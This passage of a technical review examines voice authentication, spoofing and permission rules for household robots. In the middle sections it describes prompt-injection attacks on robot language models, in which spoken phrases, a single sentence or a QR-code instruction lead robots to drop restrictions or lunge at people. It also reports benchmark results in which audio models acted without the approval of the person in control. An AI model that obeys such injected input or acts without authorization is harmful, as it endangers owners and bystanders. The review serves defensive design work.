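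A test with 50 people provides 1,225 pairs to compare but only 50 voices, and a single "wolf", the biometrics term for someone who resembles many other people, appears in 49 of those pairs. In *Identities, Not Pairs*, Khazem (2026) studied systems that match images and found that a common way of setting the threshold from all the pairs led to as much as 2.87 times the intended false acceptance rate. The exact figure may not carry over to voices, but voice tests that reuse the same speakers have the same problem.

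### Short commands

Commands to voice-controlled devices typically last less than two seconds, according to *Beyond Short Segments* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026). Such short speech contains few of the sounds and little of the rhythm that distinguish one person from another. The table shows that equal error rates rise as the speech gets shorter. VoxCeleb is a standard benchmark of mostly English recordings of celebrities, and CN-Celeb is a more difficult Chinese set. The first two columns show results from *FineSpeaker* (2026) for the network that did best on full VoxCeleb recordings. The last two show Kang and colleagues' results on VoxCeleb.

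| Length of speech | Best network, VoxCeleb | Same network, CN-Celeb | Conventional training | Trained for short speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.6% | 7.5% | 1.0% | |
| 3 seconds | | | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6% | 13.8% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 4.2% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.3% | 23.1% | | |

If a robot hears 90 commands a day from its owner and 10 from other people, an equal error rate of 1% means it wrongly refuses about one of the owner's commands a day and wrongly accepts about three commands from other people a month. At 18.4%, it would refuse about 17 of the owner's commands a day and accept about 55 from other people a month. Training for short speech more than halves both error rates for one-second commands, but makes the system less accurate on three-second ones. A robot could use different networks for short and long commands.

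Errors are higher still in everyday recordings. Gautam took 400 real customer calls and inserted another person's speech, at reduced volume, into the silences. The networks used each caller's first 15 seconds as the enrolment sample, then distinguished the caller from the other voice in clips of less than a second. The best equal error rate was 28.7%, rising to 30.6% on live calls.

The ranking of the networks also changed. One network design, ECAPA-TDNN, had an error rate of 29.8% in the controlled test and 51.3% on live calls, which is no better than guessing. In *FineSpeaker*, the same design had an error rate of just under 1% on full VoxCeleb recordings. A low error rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network will work well with a robot's microphone, room and users.

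### Distance, noise and other voices

A household robot usually hears people from across a room. Recent error rates for speaker verification at that distance are hard to find, although the FFSVC 2020 test set covers it. The evidence is better for related tasks. *FFASR* (2026) tested speech recognizers, which got 4.4% of words wrong when the speaker was close. In simulated distant speech, they got 10.1% wrong with little background noise and 41.3% wrong with a lot.

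*FineSpeaker* also tested diarization, which is working out who spoke when. With the same setting, its network had an error rate of 10.6% on a varied set of recordings and 22.3% on meetings recorded with one distant microphone. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the microphone's distance may not explain the whole gap.

Background voices cause more recognition errors than other noise. Katav, Moshe and Cohen (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments*, added noise to VoxCeleb recordings. When sounds such as thunder, footsteps and rustling paper were as loud as the speaker, the ECAPA-TDNN network had an equal error rate of 3.3%. Equally loud babble, a mix of many people talking, raised it to 19.1%. When the babble was about three times as powerful as the speaker's voice, the rate was 34.9%. Babble contains the same kinds of sound that the network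 uses to recognize a person, so the embedding describes several people at once.

Removing noise from the sound first often makes voice recognition less accurate. In Katav and colleagues' test, a noise-removal program raised the error rate in equally loud ordinary noise from 3.3% to 7.7%. Gautam found that one such program raised the error rate by 2 to 5 percentage points for each of the four networks that were otherwise usable. These programs are designed to make speech pleasant and easy to understand, but they also smooth out details that distinguish one voice from another. Gautam recommends sending the cleaned sound to the speech recognizer and the original to the voice check.

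Gan, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *UNet-Based Fusion and Exponential Moving Average Adaptation for Noise-Robust Speaker Recognition*, had more success by giving the system both the noisy sound and two cleaned copies. They trained one network to combine the three, and gradually adapted the network that produces the embeddings. The error rate fell from 13.8% to 7.0% in babble as loud as the speech, and from 8.6% to 5.4% in other noise at that level. It also fell on clean speech, from 3.0% to 2.6%.

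Both tests used general collections of noise, which are a poor substitute for the sound of a robot. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026) explains that arms and wheeled robots produce noise from motors, fans and drivetrains, while legged robots add footsteps whose sound varies with the floor. A filter designed for one robot may therefore fail on another, or on the same robot when it walks from carpet onto tile. A robot can avoid some of this noise simply by standing still while someone is speaking.

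### Children and relatives

Most speaker verification systems handle a six-year-old's voice badly. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, tested a system trained on adults with children from kindergarten to grade 10. The equal error rates were 0.8% for adults, 6.2% for tenth graders, and about 31% for children in kindergarten and first grade. Retraining on children's speech lowered the kindergarten rate to 8.9% but raised the adult rate to 7.0%. A combined system, which estimates whether the speaker is a child and weights the two networks accordingly, had rates of 8.9% for kindergartners and 1.9% for adults.

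The system confused children with one another in these tests, which compared only children of similar age. It would probably mistake a six-year-old for an adult owner much less often, but the tests didn't measure that.

An estimate of whether the speaker is a child may be more useful to a robot than the child's exact identity. The part of the combined system that makes this estimate correctly labeled 99.6% of the children's recordings and 95% of the adults'. The robot could then add "probably a child" to the structured request even if it couldn't identify the child. The true accuracy may be lower, because the children read from scripts in one collection and the adults came from online videos in another, so the classifier could have partly learned the difference between the recordings.

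A robot may also confuse members of the same family. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, used recordings of public figures and their relatives. Their best network had an equal error rate of 5.3% when the other speaker was unrelated and 9.8% when the other speaker was a relative. Siblings of the same sex were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister. Relatives made up only 3.4% of the comparisons between different people, so they raised the overall error rate only slightly, to 5.4%.

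A home has a very different mix of voices. Mishra and Kinnunen write the false acceptance rate as a weighted average of the rates for different groups, which in this case gives

FAR = ρ × FAR(relatives) + (1 − ρ) × FAR(unrelated people),

where ρ is the share of other people's attempts that come from relatives. As an illustration, suppose that a system accepts relatives 10% of the time and unrelated people 1% of the time. In a test where 3.4% of attempts come from relatives, the overall rate is 1.3%. In a home where relatives make 80% of the attempts, it is 8.2%. With 10 commands a day from people other than the owner, the robot would accept about 25 a month instead of four.

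Household members also tend to share a language and an accent, which leaves a system fewer differences to tell them apart by. Gautam's callers were mostly men who spoke Hindi. Dropping 100 of the 192 numbers in one network's embedding didn't increase the error rate for these callers, apparently because the dropped numbers mainly encoded language and gender. Those numbers might help a system distinguish an owner from a foreign visitor, but not from a brother.

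### Voices that change

A stored voice sample becomes less reliable over time. *VoxAging* (2025) followed speakers over ten years and found that errors increased for both sexes. By the tenth year, the equal error rate was 6.8% for women and 4.1% for men. People over 60 showed the smallest change, and people in their forties showed the largest.

Children's voices change much faster. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used extra synthetic training speech and another training method. These reduced errors by 19.4% when the enrolment sample was one year old, but by only 6.1% when it was three years old. A family would do better to re-enrol its children every year than to rely on such methods.

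Illness can change a voice overnight. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* also lists vocal damage, medical treatment and hormonal changes as causes of lasting change. Recent error rates for people who are ill are scarce. This is a serious gap for assistive robots because some conditions that limit the use of the arms also affect speech, so a voice-controlled arm may most often reject the people who depend on it most. A robot for such a user needs another way to confirm identity, such as a button on the wheelchair.

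### Tests on robots

Few researchers have measured voice recognition on an actual robot. Many social robots recognize people by face instead. For example, the robot receptionist in *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) takes an average of 1.9 seconds to match a face.

Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, tested both methods on Furhat, a talking robot head. Thirty young adults took part in pairs, and each enrolled by reading a sentence aloud. In one session, each pair discussed a topic with the robot. In the other, each person had a separate conversation with the robot, and they took turns. The table gives the percentage of utterances for which each method named the right person, the wrong person or nobody.

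| Method and session | Right person | Wrong person | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, group discussion | 18.4% | 4.5% | 77.0% |
| Voice, separate conversations | 26.8% | 0.4% | 72.8% |
| Face, group discussion | 80.0% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Face, separate conversations | 94.7% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

The voice system usually returned no identification, even with a microphone array and only two people to distinguish. Abbo and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to overlapping speech and short utterances.

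Face recognition was much more useful for keeping a conversation going, but the two methods are closer for authorization. When the voice system named someone in the group discussion, it was right 80% of the time, the same as the face system. The face system named the wrong person for 19.5% of all utterances, compared with 4.5% for the voice system. If a system names no one, the robot can ask a question, but a wrong name could give someone else the owner's permissions. The test doesn't show how either method would treat a stranger asking for a knife, because all the participants were enrolled and Furhat has no arms.

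### What reduces the errors

The simplest improvement is to use more speech. Using two seconds of speech instead of one cut the equal error rate by 61% and 72% in the two conventional VoxCeleb tests, and by 22% on CN-Celeb. The robot should therefore analyze the wake phrase and the command together. It should also avoid confirming a dangerous request with a yes-or-no question, because "yes" is too short to identify anyone reliably. Asking the speaker to repeat "bring me the kitchen knife" would provide a second sample of useful length.

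Gautam suggests combining the scores from several utterances in the same call. That is safer than letting the speaker try again after each refusal. If the false acceptance rate is 1%, the false rejection rate is 5% and attempts are independent, a second chance lowers false rejections to 0.25% but nearly doubles false acceptances, to about 2%.

Fixed phrases should help too, because when the words are always the same, differences in sound are more likely to come from the speaker. FFSVC 2020 has separate tests for fixed and free phrases, according to *Adaptive Data Augmentation with NaturalSpeech3 for Far-field Speaker Verification* (2025). But people want to ask a robot for many different things, so a fixed phrase works better as a password before a risky action than as the command itself.

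More enrolment samples make the stored average more reliable, but only up to a point. Suppose each embedding contains random error with a variance of σ², and the errors are independent. The average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the average and a new command has a variance of

σ²(1 + 1/n).

Going from one sample to four lowers this from 2σ² to 1.25σ². No number of samples can lower it below σ², because the new command is still a single short recording. Samples from one sitting also share the same room and state of health, so their errors aren't independent. Recording in several rooms on different days would work better.

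A microphone array can estimate which direction a voice comes from, because the sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses an array to find a speaker and then moves its microphones closer. In tests of six arrangements of speech and noise, each at about four noise levels, the arm failed to locate the speech only once. Moving closer should also help with recognition, but an arm holding a knife would have to stay a safe distance from the speaker.

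Direction is most useful together with a camera. Abbo and colleagues show how often a robot can identify someone by face when it can't by voice. How much adding a face check improves security depends on whether the robot requires both the voice and the face to match or accepts either. Suppose that each check has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and that their errors are independent. If the robot requires both to match, it wrongly accepts 0.01% of other people's attempts and refuses the owner 9.75% of the time. If either match is enough, it wrongly accepts about 2% of other people's attempts and refuses the owner 0.25% of the time. Requiring both is suitable for the knife, while accepting either is enough for a cup of water. The errors won't be fully independent in a family, because brothers who sound alike often look alike.

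The robot must also check that the face and the voice belong to the same person. If the owner sits silently in front of the camera while a visitor gives an order from behind the robot, a face match is evidence only that the owner is in the room. A microphone array can show that the voice came from somewhere else, and a camera can show whether the owner's mouth was moving. Neither check works if the speaker is out of view or has their back to the robot, as people in a kitchen often do.

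## Which unauthorized voices get past the check?

The error rates for speaker verification come from tests in which people speak in their own voices. But someone who wants a robot to open the front door could play a recording of the owner, speak just after the owner has said the wake phrase, or send the command over Bluetooth. In each case the voice check relies on a false assumption, so matching voices more accurately wouldn't help much.

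### Robots with no voice check

Some robots, such as VoiceGuard's wheelchair arm, never compare the speaker's voice with an enrolled one, so anyone who says the wake phrase can give them orders.

*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, showed an attack on commercial humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The presenters used "a single spoken/text sentence" to get the robot's language model to ignore its restrictions, then took control of the system it ran on. Their wording suggests that either speech or text was enough.

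At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the BT6 team demonstrated a related attack on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team used only the robot's own camera and microphone and two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. In one test, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context, and the system could then choose more aggressive behavior. Antipov gives no success rate and doesn't say whether a person or a loudspeaker produced the phrases. In another test, the robot's camera read a QR code that contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump.

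BT6 described three kinds of failure. An outside instruction can make the robot move against its task or its safety requirements. Material from the attacker can replace the operator as the source of commands. Earlier material can make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. Because of this third kind, the system has to check the voice behind all speech before it enters the model's context, not just the voice behind recognizable commands. An overheard remark may contain no command and still change how the model treats the owner's next one. Checking voices would still not stop the QR code attack, which involves no speech.

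### The owner's voice from a loudspeaker

A good recording of the owner scores well in speaker verification because it is the owner's voice. The match is correct, but the system also treats it as a sign that the owner is speaking now.

A recording can only repeat something the owner once said. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) points out that synthetic speech, by contrast, can produce entirely new sentences. An attacker with enough of the owner's speech to copy the voice can therefore fake the command "Open the front door" without a recording of the owner saying it.

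*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cloned voices pass a voice check. The researchers took 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and cloned every voice with three open-source programs. They set the check's threshold so strictly that only 0.01% of ordinary attempts by other people would get through. The clones from the three programs got through 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time.

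Any threshold high enough to stop most of the best clones would also reject many of the owner's own commands. The clones' average similarity to the real voices ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Hong and colleagues describe the systems they tested as commercial, but the network was ECAPA-TDNN, a published research design, so a company's product might do better or worse. They also fed the clones directly into the voice check instead of playing them through a loudspeaker in a room.

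### Detecting fake speech

One form of liveness detection checks the sound itself for signs that the speech is fake. Designers train a neural network on labeled examples of real and synthetic speech, and it learns to detect the small distortions that synthesis leaves behind. The network learns only the distortions in its training examples, which is a weakness because different synthesis programs leave different distortions.

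Hong and colleagues trained a detector on clones from their three programs, then tested it on 326 new clips, about half of them from eight synthesis systems not used in its training. They also tested it in background noise. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played fake speech in six languages through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. *EchoFake* (2025) tested detectors on a mixture of real speech, fake speech and replays of both. The table gives equal error rates, where the two errors are now missing a fake and flagging real speech.

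| Test | Familiar conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar synthesis systems (Hong and colleagues) | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Background noise (Hong and colleagues) | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Fakes played aloud and re-recorded, best detector (Müller and colleagues) | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Unfamiliar fakes and replays, detector with 2019 training data (*EchoFake*) | 6.8% | 46.3% |

Noise is the easiest of these problems to fix. When Hong and colleagues added noise to the training examples, the error rate in noise fell to 2.6%. A change of language also did fairly little harm, since their Mandarin-trained detector had error rates of 3.5% and 4.6% on two English test sets. Unfamiliar synthesis systems are harder to handle because a designer can't collect examples from programs that haven't been released. The 24.8% comes from a small test, but the *EchoFake* results are consistent with it.

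Most research on fake speech concerns audio files and phone calls. A fake voice that reaches a robot's microphone has normally been played through a loudspeaker across a room, which can hide the distortions that a detector depends on. The harder conditions in the third row are therefore the usual ones for a robot. *EchoFake* also found that replayed recordings of real people were particularly difficult to detect. These recordings contain no traces of synthesis, so a detector trained only to find such traces has no basis for flagging them.

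Suppose a cloned voice passes the voice match 56% of the time, and a detector misses 25% of fakes and wrongly flags 25% of real commands. If the two checks' errors are independent, 14% of the attacker's attempts succeed. The detector would also flag about 22 of the owner's 90 commands a day. If the detector's error rates were 0.8% instead, the attacker would succeed about 0.5% of the time and the owner would lose less than one command a day. The errors may not be independent, since a very good clone is probably more likely to pass both checks.

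### Training one system to reject strangers and fakes

A voice check that also resists fakes has to accept the owner speaking live and reject both a stranger speaking live and a copy of the owner. One way to build it is to combine a score for the voice match with a score for how genuine the sound is. The combination matters. Suppose these are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the command | Voice match | Genuineness | Average |
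|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, live | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Visitor, live | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Recording of the owner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

If the system accepts any average above 0.5, it accepts all three, because a high score on one test makes up for a low score on the other. If it requires both scores to be above 0.5, it accepts only the owner. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) trains the two detectors together, which can reduce errors in the combined decision, not just those of each detector.

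The main public test for such systems is ASVspoof, a series of challenges in which research teams compete to detect fake speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe the fifth edition in *ASVspoof 5*. One track tests fake detection alone, and the other tests speaker verification that must also resist fakes. Volunteers recorded the speech in many conditions, and for the first time the attacks included sounds altered specifically to mislead the detectors.

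The challenge tests detectors on new voices and a wider range of attacks. According to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), the training set has 400 speakers and eight attack programs, while the final test has 737 other speakers and 16 attack programs. Wang and colleagues report that the attacks seriously worsened the performance of the standard systems they supplied for comparison, and that the competing teams' systems did substantially better.

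Two features of the challenge limit how well its results apply to robots. The organizers distorted the audio by compressing it in various ways, as phone networks and music files do, but playing a voice across a kitchen distorts it differently. About 80% of the 680,774 test clips are also fake, whereas nearly all commands in a home are real. If one command in 1,000 were fake and a detector had an equal error rate of 5%, only about one warning in 54 would be for a fake command.

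### Detecting a living speaker

Another form of liveness detection measures the speaker's body, so it doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker made the fake. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses radar to measure the speaker's throat vibrations and compares them with the sound. A throat vibrates mainly at the low base frequency of the voice because the body damps the rest, while the surface of a loudspeaker vibrates with the whole sound, including the high frequencies.

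*VoxAnchor* accepted over 97% of real users. It accepted under 5% of replayed recordings at each of three volumes, and almost no synthetic speech. The synthetic speech came from one service, but the method should work about equally well on speech from others, since that also has to be played through a loudspeaker. Distance is a more serious limitation for robots. The loudspeaker in the test was 25 cm away, while a household robot may be several meters from a person facing away from it.

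*AuthGlass* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete design for smart glasses that checks liveness before identity. The prototype has 16 microphones around the frame. Some pick up sound from the air, and others vibrations through the bones of the head.

The liveness stage checks the pattern of loudness and timing across the microphones, because speech from the wearer's mouth travels around the face to reach them and produces a different pattern from sound elsewhere in the room. If the sound passes, the identity stage compares the voice, the vibrations and the same spatial pattern with the wearer's stored profile. The table shows what each stage should do in five cases.

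| Source of the sound | Liveness stage | Identity stage |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, wearing the glasses | Accept | Accept |
| A command injected from the surroundings | Reject | |
| Another person nearby | Reject | |
| A replay or synthetic copy of the owner | Reject | |
| A thief who wears the glasses and imitates the owner | Accept | Reject |

When the system rejects a voice, it falls back on another method, such as a check on the owner's phone. This also helps owners whom it wrongly rejects.

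Xu and colleagues collected speech from 42 people, who each gave 15 commands at six volumes. The liveness stage was over 96% accurate and the identity stage 97%, but these figures count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. If each stage accepted the owner at those rates, independently of the other, about 93% of the owner's commands would pass both. An owner who gave 90 commands a day would then need the fallback about six times.

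A robot across the room has no microphones on the speaker's head, either bone-conduction or ordinary. The lack of bone-conduction microphones may not be too serious, because Xu and colleagues found that their methods still worked with fewer microphones, and they demonstrate a version with five ordinary ones. The lack of any microphones on the head is much harder to make up for. The glasses can reject a bystander at the liveness stage because the owner's mouth is always in the same place relative to the microphones. A robot's liveness stage has to accept both the owner and a visitor, since both are living people somewhere in the room, so only the identity stage can tell them apart. A wheelchair user could wear a headset or glasses that send commands to the arm, which would restore much of this evidence, but nobody else could then use the arm without the device.

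### Sounds that people don't notice

If someone in the kitchen plays a recording of the owner's voice, the owner may hear it and intervene. The owner can't do this when only the microphone picks up the command. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of security research on humanoid robots, cites work showing that inaudible commands can get past voice authentication. It also cites attacks that hide a command inside harmless-sounding audio.

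The voice check works on the microphone's output, which can contain an ordinary-looking command that nobody in the room heard. If the camera doesn't show anyone's mouth moving, the robot should ask for another form of confirmation instead of ignoring the command, since the speaker may be facing away.

Attackers can also alter an audible sound slightly, so that a person notices little but the verification network scores it as someone else's voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes a 2020 attack of this kind on a network design that is now old. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the researchers fed the sound in digitally and 50% of the time when they played it through the air. Distance and echo thus weakened this attack, though they make synthetic voices harder to detect.

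### A different speaker after the wake phrase

Suppose the owner says "Hey Rudi," and a visitor adds, "bring me the kitchen knife." If the robot verifies only the wake phrase, it has good evidence that the owner spoke but none about who asked for the knife. Xu and colleagues describe voice authentication as event-driven, meaning it runs only when someone speaks. Each result therefore applies only to the speech that was checked.

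Checking the wake phrase and the command together gives the system more speech to compare, but it can hide a change of speaker. In the earlier two-number example, the owner's stored average was (0.7, 0.7) and the threshold was 0.5. Suppose the owner's wake phrase gives (0.8, 0.6) and a visitor's command gives (0.9, −0.4), which would fail on its own. If the combined recording falls halfway between them, at (0.85, 0.1), it scores 0.78 and the robot accepts the visitor's command.

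The robot should therefore compare the two parts with each other before combining them. Here their similarity is 0.49, just under the threshold, so the robot would treat them as two speakers. With real speech this comparison would often be wrong, because a wake phrase lasts only about a second. A microphone array can add evidence by showing whether the two parts came from different places, but this won't help if the owner and the visitor are standing together.

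A robot that verifies the owner once and then keeps the session open for several minutes gives everyone in the room the owner's permissions during that time. A visitor could, for example, answer the robot's confirming question as if they were the owner. For a risky action, the robot should verify the voice in the request itself.

### A deceived or coerced owner

A caller pretending to be from the pharmacy might persuade an elderly owner to have the robot hand the contents of the medicine cabinet to a courier. A burglar might force the owner to tell the robot to open the door. In both cases the owner is speaking live in their own voice, so speaker verification and liveness detection correctly accept it, but the robot is wrong to conclude that the owner freely wants the action or knows what it will lead to.

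More accurate sensors can't stop commands from a coerced or deceived owner, because the sound, the face and the throat vibrations are all genuine. Most backup methods fail too, because an attacker can also force or trick the owner into typing a password or approving a request on a phone.

Attackers can also exploit people's trust in a robot to influence what they do, as Surve and colleagues describe in their review. For example, someone who controls the robot's speech could make it say, "Your daughter is at the door. Shall I let her in?" The owner's "yes" would pass every voice check. The review gives no success rates for such attacks on owners of household robots.

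### Commands that bypass the microphone

A voice check covers only spoken commands. Robots also accept commands from phone apps, remote controls, cloud services and other programs, and these may reach the motors without passing the voice check or the rest of the validation layer.

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how he took full control of the computer responsible for a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot's movement, starting from within Bluetooth range (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The robot accepted the first contact without pairing. Later steps required that robot's secret key, but Unitree's cloud service let any account holder recover it because the service didn't check whether the account owned the robot.

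According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, attackers needed neither pairing nor credentials. The Hacker News reports more precisely that the attacker needed a Unitree account, though it didn't have to be the owner's. So the service authenticated the account without checking whether it had permission to use that robot. The attack involved no voice, so the robot's voice software had nothing to assess.

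Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published the findings. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), firmware released on September 1 reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't tested it. Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could take over another, but tested this only with two robots in one room. IEEE RAS, an engineers' society for robotics, reported in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that a similar Bluetooth flaw affected four Unitree models in 2025. The flaw's discoverers warned that infected robots could spread the attack to others nearby.

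Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums that let someone use one vacuum's digital certificate to command others. The company fixed it in July 2026. Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, could open its control page without a login. A modified app could also join the operator's session unnoticed. INCIBE lists no fix for either problem.

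A new database of publicly disclosed flaws suggests that these aren't isolated cases. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) allow an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group behind the database confirmed fixes for only 127 of the 255 and judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These figures don't measure how often anyone uses the flaws against a robot owner.

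An attacker who controls the movement computer may also be able to remove the limits on speed, force and distance that would still apply to a stranger's spoken command. Antipov reports that BT6 found a command in the Go2's software that switches off obstacle avoidance. Designers should therefore run the most important limits on separate hardware that the movement computer can't change.

Surve and colleagues identified 39 attacks and 35 defenses in 89 studies of humanoid and service robots, and found that validated defenses for the interface between people and robots are "scarce". Defenses for sensors are further along. The literature offers concrete countermeasures, such as comparing several sensors, to attacks that feed false distances to a robot's laser scanner. The review also scores the defenses of three robots, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%. Surve and colleagues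 checked the scoring with random simulations, so a score of 79.5% doesn't mean that a robot would stop 79.5% of attacks.

They recommend linking the rules for human interaction to authenticated messages inside the robot, validating sensor data before planning, and enforcing hard limits in the controller. In a voice-controlled robot, the first recommendation could mean that the motor controller accepts a command only with proof that it passed the validation layer. Commands sent from an app or over Bluetooth would then have to pass the same checks as spoken ones. The program that issues the proof would also need to run on protected hardware, because an attacker with full control of an ordinary computer could use the program to approve any command.

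## Can the robot work out who may order what?

Even when a robot correctly identifies a speaker by voice, it still has to decide whether to carry out the order. The decision depends on the speaker's role in the household, the action, the object, the place, the time and who else the action affects. For example, the robot may bring a six-year-old a cup of water but not a knife. It may bring the owner a knife, but it shouldn't carry one to the child even if the owner asks.

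### Permission rules for one household

A designer can write such rules as a table. In this example, a "second factor" is evidence other than the voice, such as a button press or an approval on a phone.

| Speaker | Fetch a cup | Fetch the kitchen knife | Unlock the front door | Change the permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | With a second factor | With a second factor |
| Owner's partner | Yes | Yes | With a second factor | Only if the owner agrees |
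| Dinner guest | Yes | While the owner is in the kitchen | No | No |
| Dog walker | Yes | No | Weekdays from noon to 2 p.m., with a second factor | No |
| Six-year-old | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unrecognized voice | Yes | No | No | No |

The last column needs the most protection, because anyone who can change the permissions can give themselves all the others.

Anyone may ask for a cup, so the robot can skip the voice check and avoid needless refusals. With a false rejection rate of 5%, checking all of the owner's 90 daily commands means about 4.5 wrong refusals a day. If 80 of the 90 are requests that anyone may make, the robot checks only ten and wrongly refuses one about every two days. The robot can also bring a knife when it can't tell whether the owner or the partner asked for it, because both are allowed to have it.

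The table has no column for the person who receives the object. One solution is to keep a list of prohibitions alongside the permissions:

allowed = (at least one permission matches) and (no prohibition matches).

If the owner says, "Take the knife to the six-year-old," the robot refuses, because a prohibition on handing sharp objects to young children overrides the owner's permission to fetch knives. The robot also refuses any command that matches no permission. To avoid writing a rule for every object in the house, the designer can group objects by hazard, for example as sharp, hot or medicinal.

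In *AGI Robotics Safety and Alignment Framework*, Garikapti proposes a broader check for robots that switch between jobs such as moving boxes in a warehouse and caring for someone at home. Before acting, the robot would compare a command with the conditions it was designed for, its current role, its hardware, its surroundings and the user's authorization level. The proposal is untested, but unlike SafeGate and VoiceGuard, it treats the user's authority as a separate input to the safety check.

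A single authorization level is too simple for the household above, though. The dinner guest may have the knife but not open the door, and the reverse is true for the dog walker. Neither ranks above the other, so the robot needs a list of permissions for each person or role.

### Guests, delegation and disagreement

*KRATOS* (2019), an access control system for smart homes, lets gu的 permissions expire and can make them depend on location. A robot could use the same approach to end the dinner guest's access to the knife at midnight. To identify who the rule covers, it would have to either enroll the guest's voice at the door or apply the rule to any adult in the kitchen while the owner is there. The second option is more convenient, but it requires the robot to tell adults from children and know where the owner is.

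A stored instruction can keep running after the person who gave it loses permission. The system in *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) checks a user's permissions when the user creates an automatic rule, but not again when the rule runs. Suppose a dog walker sets the door to unlock every weekday at noon, and the owner later hires someone else. The door will keep unlocking unless withdrawing the dog walker's permission also deletes the rule. A robot should therefore check permissions again just before it acts.

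The owner may also delegate authority by saying, "Give Anna whatever she needs for dinner." The robot should record who gave this permission, what it covers and when it ends. Anna shouldn't be able to pass it on to her son unless the owner allowed it. If Anna says, "The owner told me I could have the door key," the robot should ask the owner, because it has no evidence beyond her claim.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio models can handle a request for an action that someone else controls. In synthetic conversations between two or three people, the person in control had approved the action, rejected it or not yet decided. The model had to carry out only what that person had approved, refuse, or check with them. The best configuration, GPT Realtime 2.1 with its highest reasoning setting, was fully correct on 86.5% of the 96 English cases. The best open-weight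 model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, was fully correct on 63.5%.

Open-weight models went ahead in 28.6% of cases where the person in charge hadn't expressed a view. They did no better with an accurate transcript that named each speaker (33.3%), so mishearing wasn't the main cause. Requiring a recorded approval before the model acts would prevent this error.

Two authorized people can also disagree. Suppose the owner says, "Unlock the door for the courier," and the partner says, "No, leave it locked." If the robot obeys the latest command, the partner prevails only because they spoke last. Ranking the owner above the partner settles the conflict but gives one adult lasting power over the other. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, cites concerns that an abuser could use a robot to control or harm someone in the household. It also found little research on access control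 for robots in homes.

KRATOS has a negotiation procedure that turns conflicting demands into a shared policy. If the policy doesn't cover a conflict, a robot could choose the action that is easier to undo and tell both people what it did. In the courier's case, it would leave the door locked, and the owner could still open it by hand. The rule needs an exception for people who want to leave the house, since no adult should need another's permission to do so.

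Language models are less reliable when instructions conflict. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave models written requests from several office workers with stated levels of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the right instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when the requests were compatible and in 86.8% when they conflicted. In another test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests it relied partly on job titles instead of the stated authority. Three other models showed no clear change. In a home, a similar bias could lead a model to favor a visiting doctor over the wheelchair user who owns the robot.

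### How the speaker's identity gets lost

All these rules depend on who is speaking, but a transcript of "Bring me the kitchen knife" is the same whether the owner or the child said it. If a designer tells a language model to obey only the owner but gives it only the transcript, the model cannot follow the instruction. It can obey everyone, refuse everyone or guess from the wording. Guessing is especially risky because a visitor can easily claim to be the owner.

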